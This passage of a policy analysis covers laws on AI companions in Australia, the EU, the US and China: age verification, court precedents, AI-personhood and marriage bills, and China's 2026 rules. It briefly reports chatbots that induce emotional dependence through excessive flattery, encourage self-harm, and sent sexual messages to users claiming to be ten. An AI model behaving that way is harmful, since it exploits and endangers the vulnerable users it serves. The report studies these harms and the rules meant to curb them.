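Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, registered binding industry codes in September 2025 that cover AI companions. The codes took effect in March 2026 and require companies to protect children from sexually explicit conversations and from material that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. Services with a high risk of producing such material must use age assurance, meaning any method of establishing a user's age. Companies that do not comply can face penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

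These codes limit content but do not set a minimum age for having an AI companion. They are not aimed at a chatbot that tells a 14-year-old it loves her but produces no sexual content. An adult in Australia who wants erotic role-play may still have to pass an age check, because the company has to know which users are allowed to receive it.

In November 2025, the European Parliament voted 483 to 92, with 86 abstentions, to call for a minimum age of 16 for social media, video-sharing platforms and AI companions across the European Union, with access from 13 if parents consent. The resolution has no legal force, and only the European Commission can normally propose EU legislation. Members treated AI companions as one of several online services that might be bad for children. Because they voted on these services together, the result is weak evidence of their views on AI romance.

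| Measure | Effect on minors | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Bars them from AI companions | Awaiting a Senate vote |
| CHAT Act 2.0 | Limits romance, dependence and sexual content | Introduced in the Senate |
| CHATBOT Act | Requires parental consent for accounts | Approved by a Senate committee |
| KIDS Act | Tells users that a chatbot is AI | Passed by the House only |
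| Australian codes | Restrict sexual and self-harm content | Binding and in force |
| European Parliament resolution | Calls for a minimum age of 16 | Not binding |

### How companies establish age

In a document check, the user photographs an identity card, and software reads the date of birth and looks for signs of forgery. The service may also ask for a live selfie and compare it with the photograph on the card, to stop a teenager from using a parent's card. *AI Chatbots' Coming Age-Verification Headache* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2025) notes that OpenAI used an outside company, Yoti, which could ask users for a picture or an identity card. Document checks are the most reliable method, but they reveal the user's legal name.

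Face estimation predicts a person's age from a selfie, without needing a name, using a model trained on photographs of people whose ages are known. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six such programs in 2024, and the most accurate was off by an average of 3.1 years on a large set of visa photographs. Errors were generally larger for women's faces. A program that accurate can easily tell a 10-year-old from a 40-year-old, but it will often confuse 17-year-olds with 19-year-olds.

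Services can allow for this by setting the threshold well above 18. If an app accepts only faces that look at least 25, few 16-year-olds will get through, but many people aged 18 to 24 will have to show a document. This age group is also among the adults most likely to use a chatbot as a girlfriend or boyfriend, so the extra checks would affect many of the people who have these relationships.

Age prediction infers age from behaviour, such as what users write about and when they are online. Most users don't have to do anything, but the company must analyse their activity, which in a companion app may include intimate conversations. OpenAI announced a system of this kind in September 2025 and later had trouble with it. Companies have published few error rates for age prediction, and the published ones are hard to compare because a test that includes many users close to 18 will produce more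 mistakes.

An illustrative calculation shows why even a fairly accurate system can affect many adults. Suppose a service has 100 million users, of whom 10 per cent are minors, and its system misclassifies 10 per cent of each group:

- 10 million minors × 10 per cent = 1 million minors treated as adults
- 90 million adults × 10 per cent = 9 million adults treated as minors

The system would also correctly identify 9 million minors, so half of the 18 million people it labeled as minors would be adults. These numbers are invented, but adults will make up a large share of the people labeled as minors on any service where adults greatly outnumber minors and the error rates are similar.

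The company can reduce either error by accepting more of the other. If it tightened the system so that only 2 per cent of minors got through, but the share of adults misclassified rose to 20 per cent, it would admit 200,000 minors and misclassify 18 million adults. That could be a sensible choice under a law like the GUARD Act, which punishes companies only for admitting minors. The company could then ask everyone labelled a minor for an identity document, which would restore access for most of the adults but require millions of them to identify themselves.

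States are also moving some checks to app stores and devices. Inside Privacy's *State and Federal Developments in Minors’ Privacy in 2026* (2026) describes a Colorado law that, from July 2028, will require operating systems to ask for users' ages and pass an age signal to apps. A companion app could then learn that a user is an adult without collecting an identity document itself. But the GUARD Act accepts a device's signal only if it is based on a verified document, so an age the user typed in would not count.

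### What the Supreme Court decided about pornography

American companies and adult users could challenge age checks under the First Amendment. The leading case is *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, which the Supreme Court decided 6–3 in June 2025. It concerned a Texas law that requires websites to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. The adult industry argued that the law burdened adults, who have a right to see most of that material.

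Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, reasoned that a state may keep minors from material that is obscene for them, and that this power includes requiring proof of age. Since adults have a right to view the material but not to avoid the age check, he treated the burden on them as incidental and applied intermediate scrutiny. Under this test, a law survives if it advances an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The Court found that the Texas law met the test. Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that the Court should have applied strict scrutiny, which would have required Texas to show that no less restrictive measure would work as well.

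The ruling probably supports age checks for an app that mainly sells explicit erotic role-play. It gives less support for checks on a general assistant that only occasionally produces such material, because the Texas law covered only sites where it made up a large share of the content. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* quotes Cruz citing the decision in support of a federal bill on pornography sites, which are much more like the sites in the case than chatbots are.

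Thomas's argument begins with material that minors have no right to see, so it is harder to apply to romantic talk without explicit sex. A declaration of love is not obscene for a 15-year-old. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. It refused to create a new category of speech that states could keep from children, and it found that California had not shown that the games directly caused harm. A court that applied *Brown* to AI romance would want evidence that chatbots directly cause harm.

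The government could answer that a chatbot, unlike a game or a book, responds to a particular child and may make that child dependent. It could also argue that an age limit regulates a product's design, or that chatbot output isn't speech, a question Judge Conway left open in the Setzer case. If either argument succeeded, the reach of *Paxton* would matter much less.

In July 2026 the Supreme Court declined to block a Texas law on age checks in app stores while an appeal continues, Inside Privacy reports. The law is not limited to sexual material, so the case may eventually show how far the justices will extend *Paxton*, though the refusal of emergency relief does not settle that question. The GUARD Act's sponsors seem to have prepared for a mixed result. Under their rewritten bill, if a court strikes down one part, the rest survives, so the offences concerning sexual content could remain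 in force even if the ban on companions does not.

### Whether stigma makes the checks costlier

The adult industry also argued in *Paxton* that the stigma of pornography would deter adults from proving their age. Thomas replied that pornography had always carried a stigma, but that this had never exempted the industry from valid regulation. Kagan took the worry more seriously, distinguishing showing a card to a shop assistant from giving a website information about one's viewing habits, "respecting speech many find repulsive". She noted that the site might sell this information or lose it to hackers.

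Her concern applies at least as strongly to AI romance. Many users hide these relationships from family and friends, and an identity check can link a legal name to months of intimate messages. The sale of Character.AI showed that such messages can become an asset in a bankruptcy. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights warns that smaller companion companies may be tempted to use age data for advertising because they have less money than firms like OpenAI.

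The GUARD Act would forbid companies from selling or sharing age-check data and require them to delete it once they no longer needed it. This protection is useful, but it doesn't cover users' conversations with the AI. Frequent rechecks could also make it harder to delete age-check data quickly.

The service determines how much an age check reveals about a user. An adult who proves their age to use an app called an AI girlfriend discloses a great deal about their love life, whereas a check required for every use of ChatGPT discloses almost nothing about it. When the Judiciary Committee narrowed the age checks from all chatbots to companions, it spared many adults a check but made the remaining checks more embarrassing. If the app store sent an age signal, the companion company would not see the document proving the user's age, but the store would still know which app they had downloaded.

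No published study appears to have measured how many adults would give up an AI partner rather than prove their age. Researchers could ask some people to verify their age for a companion app and others for a less stigmatised adult service, using the same method and privacy promises, and compare how many refuse. Some who refused would probably move to services that ignore the rules, or run a freely available model on their own computer, where nobody checks their age or watches for signs of suicide risk.

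## US bills that reach adults: AI marriage and emotional relationships

The federal age-check bills would still let verified adults have AI partners. A few state bills go further and would either deny these relationships legal standing or make it a crime to build the AI partner. Their sponsors cannot rely on child protection alone, so these bills help show how much moral disapproval can influence legislation without that argument.

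### Ohio's House Bill 469

Republican state representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced Ohio's *H. B. No. 469* in October 2025. The bill would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes" under state law. It would bar an AI from being the spouse or domestic partner of a human or another AI, or from holding any similar status. Under the bill, any attempt to marry an AI is "void and has no legal effect".

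The marriage clause carries no penalty. An Ohioan could still hold a wedding like Yurina Noguchi's and buy a $15 online "certificate of commitment" like the kind described in *People Are ‘Marrying’ Chatbots. These Lawmakers Want to Stop Them* (Parham, 2026). The state would give the ceremony no legal effect, as is the case now, because US law does not recognise marriage between a human and an AI.

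One of the bill's twelve sections covers marriage. Others bar AI systems from owning property or serving as company directors, and hold owners, users or developers responsible for harm an AI causes. Evans (2025) reports in *What’s in Ohio’s proposal banning AI personhood* that Claggett called the marriage ban an "amusing" part of something much bigger. He wanted courts to say that "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind".

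Claggett's other reason is religious. He told Evans that humans differ from any machine because they bear the image of God ("imago dei"), and that a donkey able to speak would still be a donkey. He wrote to Parham that a "'voice' is not a soul". He also showed Evans a post about a Japanese woman, probably Noguchi, who had married her AI boyfriend, as proof that such marriages happen, but he did not say that the marriage had hurt her. His objection is closer to the judgment that AI romance is unnatural than to revulsion, because it concerns what a machine is.

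### The practical case for a marriage bar

Evans also reports a better argument for the clause, which is that it would stop an AI from making financial or medical decisions for a human spouse. People can accept this argument without finding AI romance distasteful. In many states, a husband or wife is among the first people doctors ask about treatment when a patient cannot speak, and a spouse can usually inherit without a will. A chatbot runs on a company's servers, and the company can change how it behaves overnight, as Replika's users discovered. If the law treated the chatbot as a spouse, its maker could influence a customer's medical care and collect the estate.

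But existing law already prevents this, because no state lets a machine marry. The clause would matter only if a court or a later legislature changed that. It also would not address a more likely danger, which is that a sick person might follow a chatbot's advice because they trust it, even without being married to it. The bill has no specific provision on medical decisions.

The property section could even harm the people it might protect. It assigns assets "associated with an AI system" to whoever is responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. If a widow left her savings to her AI companion, the company that made it could argue that it now owned the money. A court might well reject that reading, but the drafters could have ruled it out.

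Liability is a stronger reason for the rest of the bill than for the marriage clause, because a legislature could write the liability rule without mentioning marriage. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that supports the bill, told Evans it would stop a corporation from blaming its "AI agent" for financial or physical harm. If so, a companion company could not tell a bereaved family that the chatbot alone was responsible.

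A state can also bar marriage to AI without settling whether AI is sentient. Cory Scott of Cleveland State University pointed out to Evans that no state lets people marry animals, which are sentient. In *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), Tony Rost objects that bills like Ohio's declare a scientific question permanently settled, with no expiry date or provision for new evidence. He cites a survey of 582 AI researchers whose median estimate was a 25 to 30 per cent chance that AI will have some inner experience within a decade. Legislators could instead base a marriage ban on a machine's present inability to give legal consent or take on a spouse's duties, and revisit the ban if that changed.

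### Similar bills and earlier personhood laws

Idaho denied AI legal personhood in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Idaho acted before ChatGPT existed, so romance with chatbots was unlikely to be the main concern. These laws group AI with animals and inanimate objects. The sponsor of Utah's law said he wanted to stop personhood from being "weaponized". Some later bills had more to do with rivers than with chatbots. Rost describes a Washington bill, introduced after voters in one city gave a river legal rights, that listed AI alongside weather and astronomical objects.

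Tennessee passed a narrower law in April 2026 that excludes AI, software and machines from the definition of "person" in state law. The votes were 93–2 and 26–6, according to the legislation tracker FastDemocracy. The sponsors gave several reasons in their announcement, Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths*. Representative Michele Reneau mentioned AI chief executives and people whose "intense emotional attachments" to chatbots had ended in suicide. Senator Mark Pody wanted a line between AI and "God-created life". The suicides are a serious harm, but a new definition of "person" would not have prevented them, because a teenager can become attached to a chatbot that has no legal rights.

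In Missouri, state senator Joe Nicola's AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act would have denied AI the rights of a spouse and the ability to identify as male or female. Nicola, a pastor who believes in "biblical marriage" between a man and a woman, asked Parham what would keep people "from marrying their animal or a tree" if they could marry an AI. The obvious answer is consent, which AI, animals and trees cannot give. Another Republican, Mike Moon, sponsored a bill with a similar bar on AI spouses, according to *Bills would prohibit AI from being spouses, therapists and managers* (Didonna, 2026).

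Nicola's bill passed the Missouri Senate, but a House committee rejected it unanimously in May 2026. The Missouri Chamber of Commerce and Americans for Prosperity, a free-market campaign group, had argued that it would stifle innovation and extend government too far. The defeat probably did not reflect support for AI marriage, since a House committee also voted 10–0 for the House's own bill declaring AI nonsentient, according to the Missouri House of Representatives' *HCS HBs 1746 & 1769*.

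Representative Maynard's reasons for sponsoring Oklahoma's bill mostly concerned corporate responsibility rather than love. In Kiowa County Press' *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*, Maynard worries that a company could blame a self-driving car for a crash, or a chatbot for what it told a suicidal child.

### Tennessee's felony for training a companion

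Tennessee also considered a bill that would have taken AI companions away from adults. Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill 1493* (2026), which Senator Becky Massey filed in December 2025, would have made it a crime to "knowingly train" AI for any of eight purposes. These included to encourage suicide, to encourage homicide, to "provide emotional support", to "develop an emotional relationship with, or otherwise act as a companion to, an individual", and to simulate a human being in appearance, voice or mannerisms.

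Each violation would have been a Class A felony, the class that includes second-degree murder in Tennessee and carries 15 to 60 years in prison. An aggrieved person could also have sued for $150,000 without proving the size of the loss, and a judge could have ordered the AI shut down until the company retrained it. The bill mentions minors only to let a guardian sue on their behalf, so the crime would have been the same for an AI used only by adults.

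The bill would have punished makers but not users. However, its definition of a "person" included individuals, so an amateur who trained a model at home to be her own partner could have committed the same felony as a company. Noguchi, who shaped Klaus by giving ChatGPT instructions, would probably not have committed it, because most people don't consider instructing a finished model to be training.

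Tennessee's bill would also have put ordinary assistants at risk. National Law Review's *Tennessee's AI Bill Would Criminalize the Training of AI Chatbots* (2026) warns that it covered mainstream features of virtually every major chatbot. The drafters borrowed California's definition of a companion chatbot, which exempts customer service bots and simple voice assistants, but they made it a crime to train "artificial intelligence", a wider term that those exemptions do not limit. Read literally, the bill would have made it a felony to knowingly train a telephone helpline to sound human.

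None of the eight purposes in Massey's bill mentions romance or sex. The bill would have outlawed a chatbot that comforted a widower as well as one that flirted with him, although Americans in the 100-use survey rated emotional support in a crisis slightly acceptable and AI romance clearly unacceptable. The bill therefore seems motivated more by alarm about attachment to machines that imitate people than by disgust at AI romance, but its text contains no findings that would confirm this.

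LegiList's *SB 1493* explains that on 23 April 2026 the Senate replaced the whole bill, including the felony, with an advisory council on AI safety, and that the House replaced the council with a study. The Senate accepted the House's version the same day, and the governor signed it on 22 May. FastDemocracy records that senators backed the council 27–0, the House backed the study 88–0, and senators then accepted the study 26–4. None of these votes was on the felony, so they don't measure support for it.

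The study went to TACIR, a state commission that advises Tennessee's legislature. TACIR's *Research Plan* (2026) is titled "AI and Child Safety", and the study is to examine risks "especially for children and youth". The plan discusses delusions, self-harm and emotional dependency, but does not mention romance or sex. The only chatbot bill that passed with its restrictions intact bars chatbots from presenting themselves as qualified mental health professionals.

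Legislators may have dropped the felony provision because it was badly drafted, because companies objected, or because of pressure from Washington. President Trump's executive order against state AI regulation makes an exception for child safety, but a felony covering adults' chatbots could not easily have qualified for it. StateScoop reports that legislators significantly narrowed a different Tennessee AI bill after the White House reviewed it.

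### What courts allow when the only ground is morality

If a state banned AI intimacy for adults, a court might have to decide whether moral disapproval is a sufficient reason for the ban. The leading case is *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that criminalized sex between people of the same sex. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the majority that a state may not prohibit a practice merely because most people have traditionally thought it immoral. Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, arguing that this reasoning would end all legislation based on morals.

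Kennedy limited the ruling by listing what the case did not involve, including minors, people who might be injured or coerced, prostitution, and formal recognition of a relationship. A bar on AI marriage concerns only recognition, so *Lawrence* is little help in challenging HB 469. The ruling is more relevant to a law that punishes private conduct.

Federal appeals courts then disagreed about whether states could ban the sale of sex toys. In *Williams v. Morgan* (2007), the Eleventh Circuit upheld Alabama's ban. It held that public morality was still a legitimate reason for a law, and distinguished *Lawrence* because Alabama had banned commercial sales, not private use. In *Reliable Consultants v. Earle* (2008), the Fifth Circuit struck down a similar Texas law. It reasoned that people have a right to private sexual behaviour, and that a state burdens this right when it stops them from buying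 what they need to exercise it. Texas also said it was protecting children, but the judges saw no rational connection between that aim and a ban on sales to adults. The Supreme Court has never resolved the conflict.

Suppose a state made it a crime to sell adults access to a chatbot for erotic role-play, and defended the law only by calling the practice degrading. The ban would probably survive a privacy challenge in Alabama, Florida or Georgia, where *Williams* binds federal trial judges. The state would find it harder to punish someone for running an erotic model on their own computer, because the *Williams* court relied on the difference between sale and use. In Texas, Louisiana or Mississippi, *Reliable Consultants* would favour the company and its customers. Neither ruling binds federal courts in Ohio and Tennessee, which belong to a third circuit.

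Chatbots are fairly comparable to sex toys here, because both cases covered devices that people use alone. But courts have become less willing to extend privacy rights since *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022). In that case, the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion and asked whether a right not listed in the Constitution has deep roots in the nation's history. The majority said it was not casting doubt on *Lawrence*, but a judge could still follow *Lawrence* and refuse to extend it to software.

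Customers might have a stronger case under the First Amendment if courts decide that a chatbot's output is speech, a question Judge Conway left open in the Setzer case. A state may ban obscene material even for adults, but it needs a compelling reason to ban other sexual speech, so tender or mildly erotic conversation would be much better protected than the most explicit role-play.

In practice, a state would probably not defend its law on disapproval alone. When no fundamental right or protected speech is at stake, judges usually accept any legitimate reason the legislature could have had, even one it never mentioned. The state's lawyers could argue that erotic chatbots make people dependent, and they might not have to prove it. The court would then not need to decide whether disapproval was enough to justify the law.

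### How far the bills got

| Bill | Effect on intimacy between adults and AI | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tennessee HB 849 | None directly; AI is not a "person" | Law since April |
| Oklahoma HB 3546 | None directly; denies AI personhood | Passed the House 94–2; no full Senate vote listed |
| Nicola's Missouri bill | Denies AI the status of spouse | Rejected in a House committee |
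| Ohio HB 469 | Voids any marriage to AI | No committee vote listed |
| Tennessee SB 1493 | Makes training a companion a felony | Replaced by a study |

Claggett's bill is before the Ohio House's technology committee, which he chairs, according to Fox News. But the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* lists no hearing since November 2025. Parham found that he was still revising the text in August 2026, and Trau (2026), in *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*, did not expect the legislature to pass any AI rules before its December deadline. Bills that have not passed by the end of the two-year session must be reintroduced.

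The listed witnesses in Ohio included TechNet, a technology trade group, and a medical-freedom group, but no organisation of people with AI partners. TechNet criticised the bill's broad definition of AI and its liability rules, which it called an "existential risk" for developers. Business groups opposed Nicola's bill on similar grounds. Marriage bars have therefore stalled mainly because their sponsors attached them to rules that could cost companies money. A bill that dealt with marriage alone might pass easily, since it would not remove any legal right that people now have.

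Tennessee allows a closer comparison because the same legislature handled two bills in the same month. It passed a definition that required almost nothing of adults and companies, and turned the bill that would have restricted them heavily into a study about children. So disapproval of AI relationships, often expressed in religious terms, has been enough to get bills written and win votes for a statement of principle, but not to take an AI companion away from an adult in any of these states. No legislature here has voted on a carefully drafted ban on AI romance, and the federal order and the breadth of the Tennessee felony make it hard to say how one would have fared.

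## China's 2026 rules on humanlike AI

American legislators have mostly left adults free to have AI partners. No Chinese law forbade adults to have them either, but many lost theirs in July 2026. National rules on humanlike AI took effect on 15 July, and several of China's largest technology companies responded by closing their companion services. *'I still miss him'* (Fu, 2026) reports that Li Linlin, 24, who had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years, cried for days and never got to say goodbye.

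### What the measures require

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, and four other government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Administration of AI Anthropomorphic Interactive Services on 10 April 2026. Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* contains a full English translation. The Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), helps where the English is ambiguous.

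The measures cover AI services for the Chinese public that imitate a person's personality, thinking and style of communication, and that provide "continuous emotional interaction" such as care or companionship. Customer service bots, work assistants and educational tools are exempt unless they also provide this kind of interaction. A general assistant is therefore exempt when used for tasks such as fixing a spreadsheet, but may be covered if someone confides in it every night for months.

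The text does not specify how emotional or how long an exchange must be for the rules to apply. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) describes a test that the legal scholar Hong Yanqing proposed while the rules were in draft. Hong would count a conversation as emotional interaction if it met two of three criteria: the AI detects the user's emotions, it adjusts its replies to them, and it shows a "structured empathetic style". An ordinary assistant that noticed a user's frustration and softened its tone would meet the first two.

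The main rules on emotional dependence apply to users of every age. Article 8 forbids companies from excessively catering to users, inducing emotional dependence or addiction, and harming users' real relationships. City-Yuwa's translation presents these as a sequence in which excessive catering causes dependence, which then damages relationships. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* treats damage to relationships as a separate violation. Under the first reading, a company could lawfully offer a devoted AI partner to a woman who kept up with her friends. Article 10 also forbids companies from making the replacement of social interaction a goal of their service.

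Companies must also tell users that they are talking to AI, remind them of the time after every two hours of continuous use, and show a prominent warning to anyone who seems over-dependent. When users sign up, companies must ask for details such as their age and a guardian or emergency contact. If a user clearly expresses an intention to commit suicide, the company must offer help and notify the guardian or emergency contact. This could save a life, but it could also reveal an AI relationship to the relative or friend the user was hiding it from.

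The rules bar companies from offering minors "virtual intimate relationships", such as virtual partners or virtual relatives. Children under 14 need a parent's consent to use any other humanlike service. A 15-year-old may still have a chatbot friend, so the rules are stricter about romance than friendship. But disgust at AI romance would not explain the ban on virtual relatives. Regulators more likely feared that children would accept chatbots as substitutes for their closest human relationships.

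For older people, companies must give guidance on healthy use, display prominent risk warnings and respond to requests for help. The measures also encourage companies to develop companionship for the elderly.

Where other laws set no penalty, regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and suspend new registrations. If a company refuses to comply or the case is serious, they must order it to stop the service and may fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The fine rises to between 100,000 and 200,000 yuan if someone's life or health has suffered. The maximum is about $30,000, roughly an eighth of what the GUARD Act would allow for a single violation. That is negligible for a company as large as ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, so the power to close a service matters much more.

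### How the final version differs from the draft

The Cyberspace Administration of China published a draft for comment on 27 December 2025 (*国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知*, 2025). The final version is stricter about minors and penalties but more lenient on most other points.

| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final version, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Humanlike AI with any emotional interaction | Only continuous emotional interaction, with named exemptions |
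| Minors | Emotional companionship with a guardian's consent | No virtual partners or relatives |
| Older people | No chatbots that simulate their relatives | Ban removed |
| Harm to relationships | No services that damage personal relationships | Linked to excessive catering and dependence |
| Suicidal users | A human takes over the conversation | The company offers help and alerts a contact |
| Two hours of use | Reminder to pause | Reminder to watch the time |
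| Training on users' chats | Needs separate consent | Needs separate consent only for sensitive personal information |
| Fines | None of its own | Up to 200,000 yuan |

The ChinaTechNews commentary *China can ban AI boyfriends. It can’t make men listen* (2026) calls the final rules "far more watered-down" and suggests that regulators listened to industry. The change on training data supports this, since Singer and Sheehan had called the original provision a major blow to AI companies and expected regulators to soften it. Regulators may have dropped the human takeover for a different reason. Jeremy Daum, a scholar of Chinese law at Yale, had warned that a stranger suddenly joining a conversation the user thought was private could make a crisis worse.

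Several of the changes favour adults with AI partners. The draft would have required both users and providers to respect "social morality", but the final version requires this only of providers. It also drops a ban on false promises that seriously affect users' behaviour, which might have applied to a chatbot that promised to love someone for ever. The ban on simulating older users' relatives, which could have deprived a widow of a chatbot modelled on her husband, was the only rule in either version that would have denied adults a particular kind of relationship.

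### Whether adults may have AI partners

The measures do not ban romance between adults and AI, either for the companies that offer it or for the adults who use it. But Fortune ran Fu's report under a headline about Beijing deleting AI boyfriends "overnight", and UTS (2026), an article from the University of Technology Sydney, summarises China's policy as "No more AI relationships". Sixth Tone's headline, *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026), is more accurate.

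The measures prohibit an adult's AI partner from producing pornography, which China bans for adults in any medium, and from using excessive flattery to make the user dependent. The two-hour reminders and the warnings about over-dependence also mildly discourage long conversations.

Romance between adults and chatbots is therefore lawful but insecure. People in love often depend on each other, so an official could find signs of dependence in almost any devoted relationship with a chatbot. A company can't be sure where the limit is until a regulator objects, and by then it may have to close the service.

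### What the companies did

Tencent removed the companion service from its assistant Yuanbao on 30 June. On 15 July, Alibaba and ByteDance discontinued the customised personas on their assistants Qwen and Doubao. Just Security reports that users had ten days' notice. Qwen's personas disappeared at once, while Doubao's users had until 15 October to move their data to Maoxiang, a ByteDance app for chatting with characters.

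Doubao had about 345 million monthly users in March and Qwen about 166 million. According to Just Security, millions of people had built relationships with personas on the two apps.

These companies went further than the measures required, since they could have kept virtual partners for adults. That would have meant identifying minors among hundreds of millions of users, watching for dependence and submitting safety assessments. By removing the personas, the companies could argue that the remaining product was an exempt assistant. ByteDance does not seem to have objected to AI romance, since it sent its users to another companion app. Luka and Character.AI had also made broader cuts than any regulator had ordered.

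When its minor mode is on, Maoxiang offers only four characters, all tutors or teachers. But its privacy policy says only that it "may" require age verification, and a teenager can register with an adult's identity number. Sixth Tone reports that several other chatbot services gained users from Doubao and Qwen and began checking identity documents. Some adults could replace their companions, but they had to identify themselves to a new company and start again with a different AI, which Li said was just not the same.

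### Which motives are on the record

Concern about dependence is the best-documented motive for the rules, appearing in both the measures themselves and the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national standards committee released in September 2025. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) quotes the framework's warning that humanlike products can lead users to form emotional dependence. The state news agency Xinhua also concentrated on dependence in its report on the day the rules took effect, *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). The report cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors in which over 20 per cent said they only wanted to chat with AI and not with real people.

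The Chinese government had long limited young people's use of video games and the internet, and the measures extend this approach to AI. Deaths in the United States seem to have added suicide to the government's concerns. Singer and Sheehan write that China had no case as widely publicised by February 2026, but that people in Chinese policy circles often cited the Character.AI lawsuit.

The measures also explicitly aim to control content. They forbid companies to generate material that endangers national security, promotes illegal religious activity or contradicts "core socialist values". Chinese chatbots already had to follow such rules, and The Star (2026) reports that they sometimes change the subject mid-conversation as a result.

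Sexual content had caused problems for companion apps before the measures existed. The AI company MiniMax withdrew its companion app Glow from several app stores in April 2023 because of pornographic content. Its product manager said that 80 per cent of users had suggestive or sexually explicit conversations with companions they had created. In June 2025 Shanghai's internet regulator summoned the makers of Zhumengdao, another companion app. According to Qian's *Why America Builds AI Girlfriends and China Makes AI Boyfriends*, the app had sent sexual messages even to users who said they were 10 years old.

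The measures impose a general duty to respect "social morality and ethical norms". An official could use this phrase to act on personal distaste. However, regulators did not write it with AI romance in mind, since China's 2023 rules on generative AI contain almost the same wording. The ban on pornography does not show a particular dislike of AI either, because it applies equally to films made by humans.

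### The birth-rate argument

The measures do not mention marriage or births, and neither does Xinhua's report. The state broadcaster, CGTN (2026), also mentions neither in its account of the regulator's reasons, which lists minors' mental well-being, data security and bias.

Observers outside the government have inferred a demographic motive from China's circumstances. The country's population fell in 2025 for the fourth year running, and UTS notes that annual births had nearly halved since 2016. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy closely, says officials dislike the idea of much of the population having relationships with chatbots that "could take them out of the marriage market" (Wall Street Journal, relayed by ChinaTechNews in *China targets chatbot romances as population crisis deepens*, 2026). But his and Singer's February analysis of the draft does not mention marriage or births.

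Qian makes the fullest case that officials with a traditional view of the family could see AI boyfriends as a threat. Analysts believe that adult women are the main users of companion apps in China, and many product managers target women aged 25 to 35. The government offers parents about $1,500 per child, and it once promoted the term "leftover women" to shame educated women into marrying. Several cities have cancelled public celebrations for the male characters in romance games.

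Qian also points to Framework 2.0, where the item on dependence comes immediately before one warning that AI is "upending conventional views on employment, childbirth, and education" and challenging the social order. The two items may be adjacent only because both describe social risks. The second is the closest that an official document comes to the birth-rate argument, but it concerns AI in general. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) quotes similar wording about fertility from the committee's first version of the framework, released in 2024, which Framework 2.0 expanded.

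The measures would also be poorly suited to raising the birth rate, since they ban virtual partners only for people too young to marry and leave them available to women aged 25 to 35. National policy has meanwhile encouraged the industry. Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, quote a 2025 State Council document calling for faster development of "companion-type" AI applications.

Officials may still have had the birth rate in mind as a background concern. A government that wanted more marriages would welcome a rule against replacing human relationships, and it would have reason not to advertise that aim to women who resent pressure to marry. But the public documents contain much stronger evidence that officials wanted to prevent dependence on AI and protect children.

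### How users and scholars reacted

Many users believed the demographic explanation. Song Wenxin, a 22-year-old designer in Chengdu, told Fu that "any virtual app getting women too engaged to give birth" gets banned. Song does not want children and says she was not very attached to AI herself. She had no inside knowledge of the policy, but her remark shows how some women understood it.

Li compared the closure to her parents separating her from a boyfriend. Other users deleted the apps in protest, tried to rebuild their partners elsewhere from saved chats, or urged people to call the authorities and the companies. On Rednote, some mourned personas they had modelled on dead relatives. Some parents of small children were relieved. Many affected people probably did not complain publicly, since users often keep these relationships private.

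Song also argued that restrictions hurt people who have nobody else. When she moved to Chengdu for her first job, she knew no one her own age, and "AI did the work" of an experienced, tolerant friend. A rule meant to protect social ties could leave some users lonelier if they lose an AI companion and have no human one to replace it. Experts quoted by Xinhua warn that, over time, people who get used to conversation without conflict may lose the ability to handle real relationships. Both could be right about different users, or about the same user at different times.

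Chinese scholars have criticised the drafting more than the aim. Dong and Wang argue that the measures define key terms poorly and use too simple a standard for deciding who is vulnerable. They want the standard to consider a user's mental state as well. This would better protect a severely depressed 30-year-old, but companies would have to learn more about their users' mental health to apply it.

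### The contrast with the American cases

Chinese regulators seem to have borrowed from California. Daum notes that the Chinese text closely follows Californian law in places. China's reminders and crisis rules also resemble those in SB 243, but its break reminders and rules on dependence cover adults as well as minors, whereas California's are for minors.

In *价值嵌入与程序防御*, Xin (2026) compares the Chinese draft with the laws of California and New York. Xin argues that American legislators let adults decide what kind of relationship to have with AI and intervene to prevent extremes such as suicide, while Chinese regulators treat users as vulnerable and consider the effect on their social relationships and on society's values. This contrast is slightly oversimplified, since Tennessee legislators considered making it a felony to train an AI companion, though that bill failed and the Chinese measures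 are in force.

An American state that restricted adults in this way might face a First Amendment challenge. The Chinese measures cite national security and "social public interests" among their purposes, and regulators could apply them to adults before any death in China had been widely publicised. The measures let the state protect relationships between people, even from a product that an adult has freely chosen. Officials could have written these rules without finding AI romance distasteful.

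## OpenAI's shelved adult mode and its rivals' rules

In October 2025 OpenAI said it would offer erotica to adults, which no American law stopped it from doing. Five months later it put the plan on hold indefinitely, although no regulator had told it to. The plan had always excluded minors, so protecting children could justify the reversal only if OpenAI could not keep them out.

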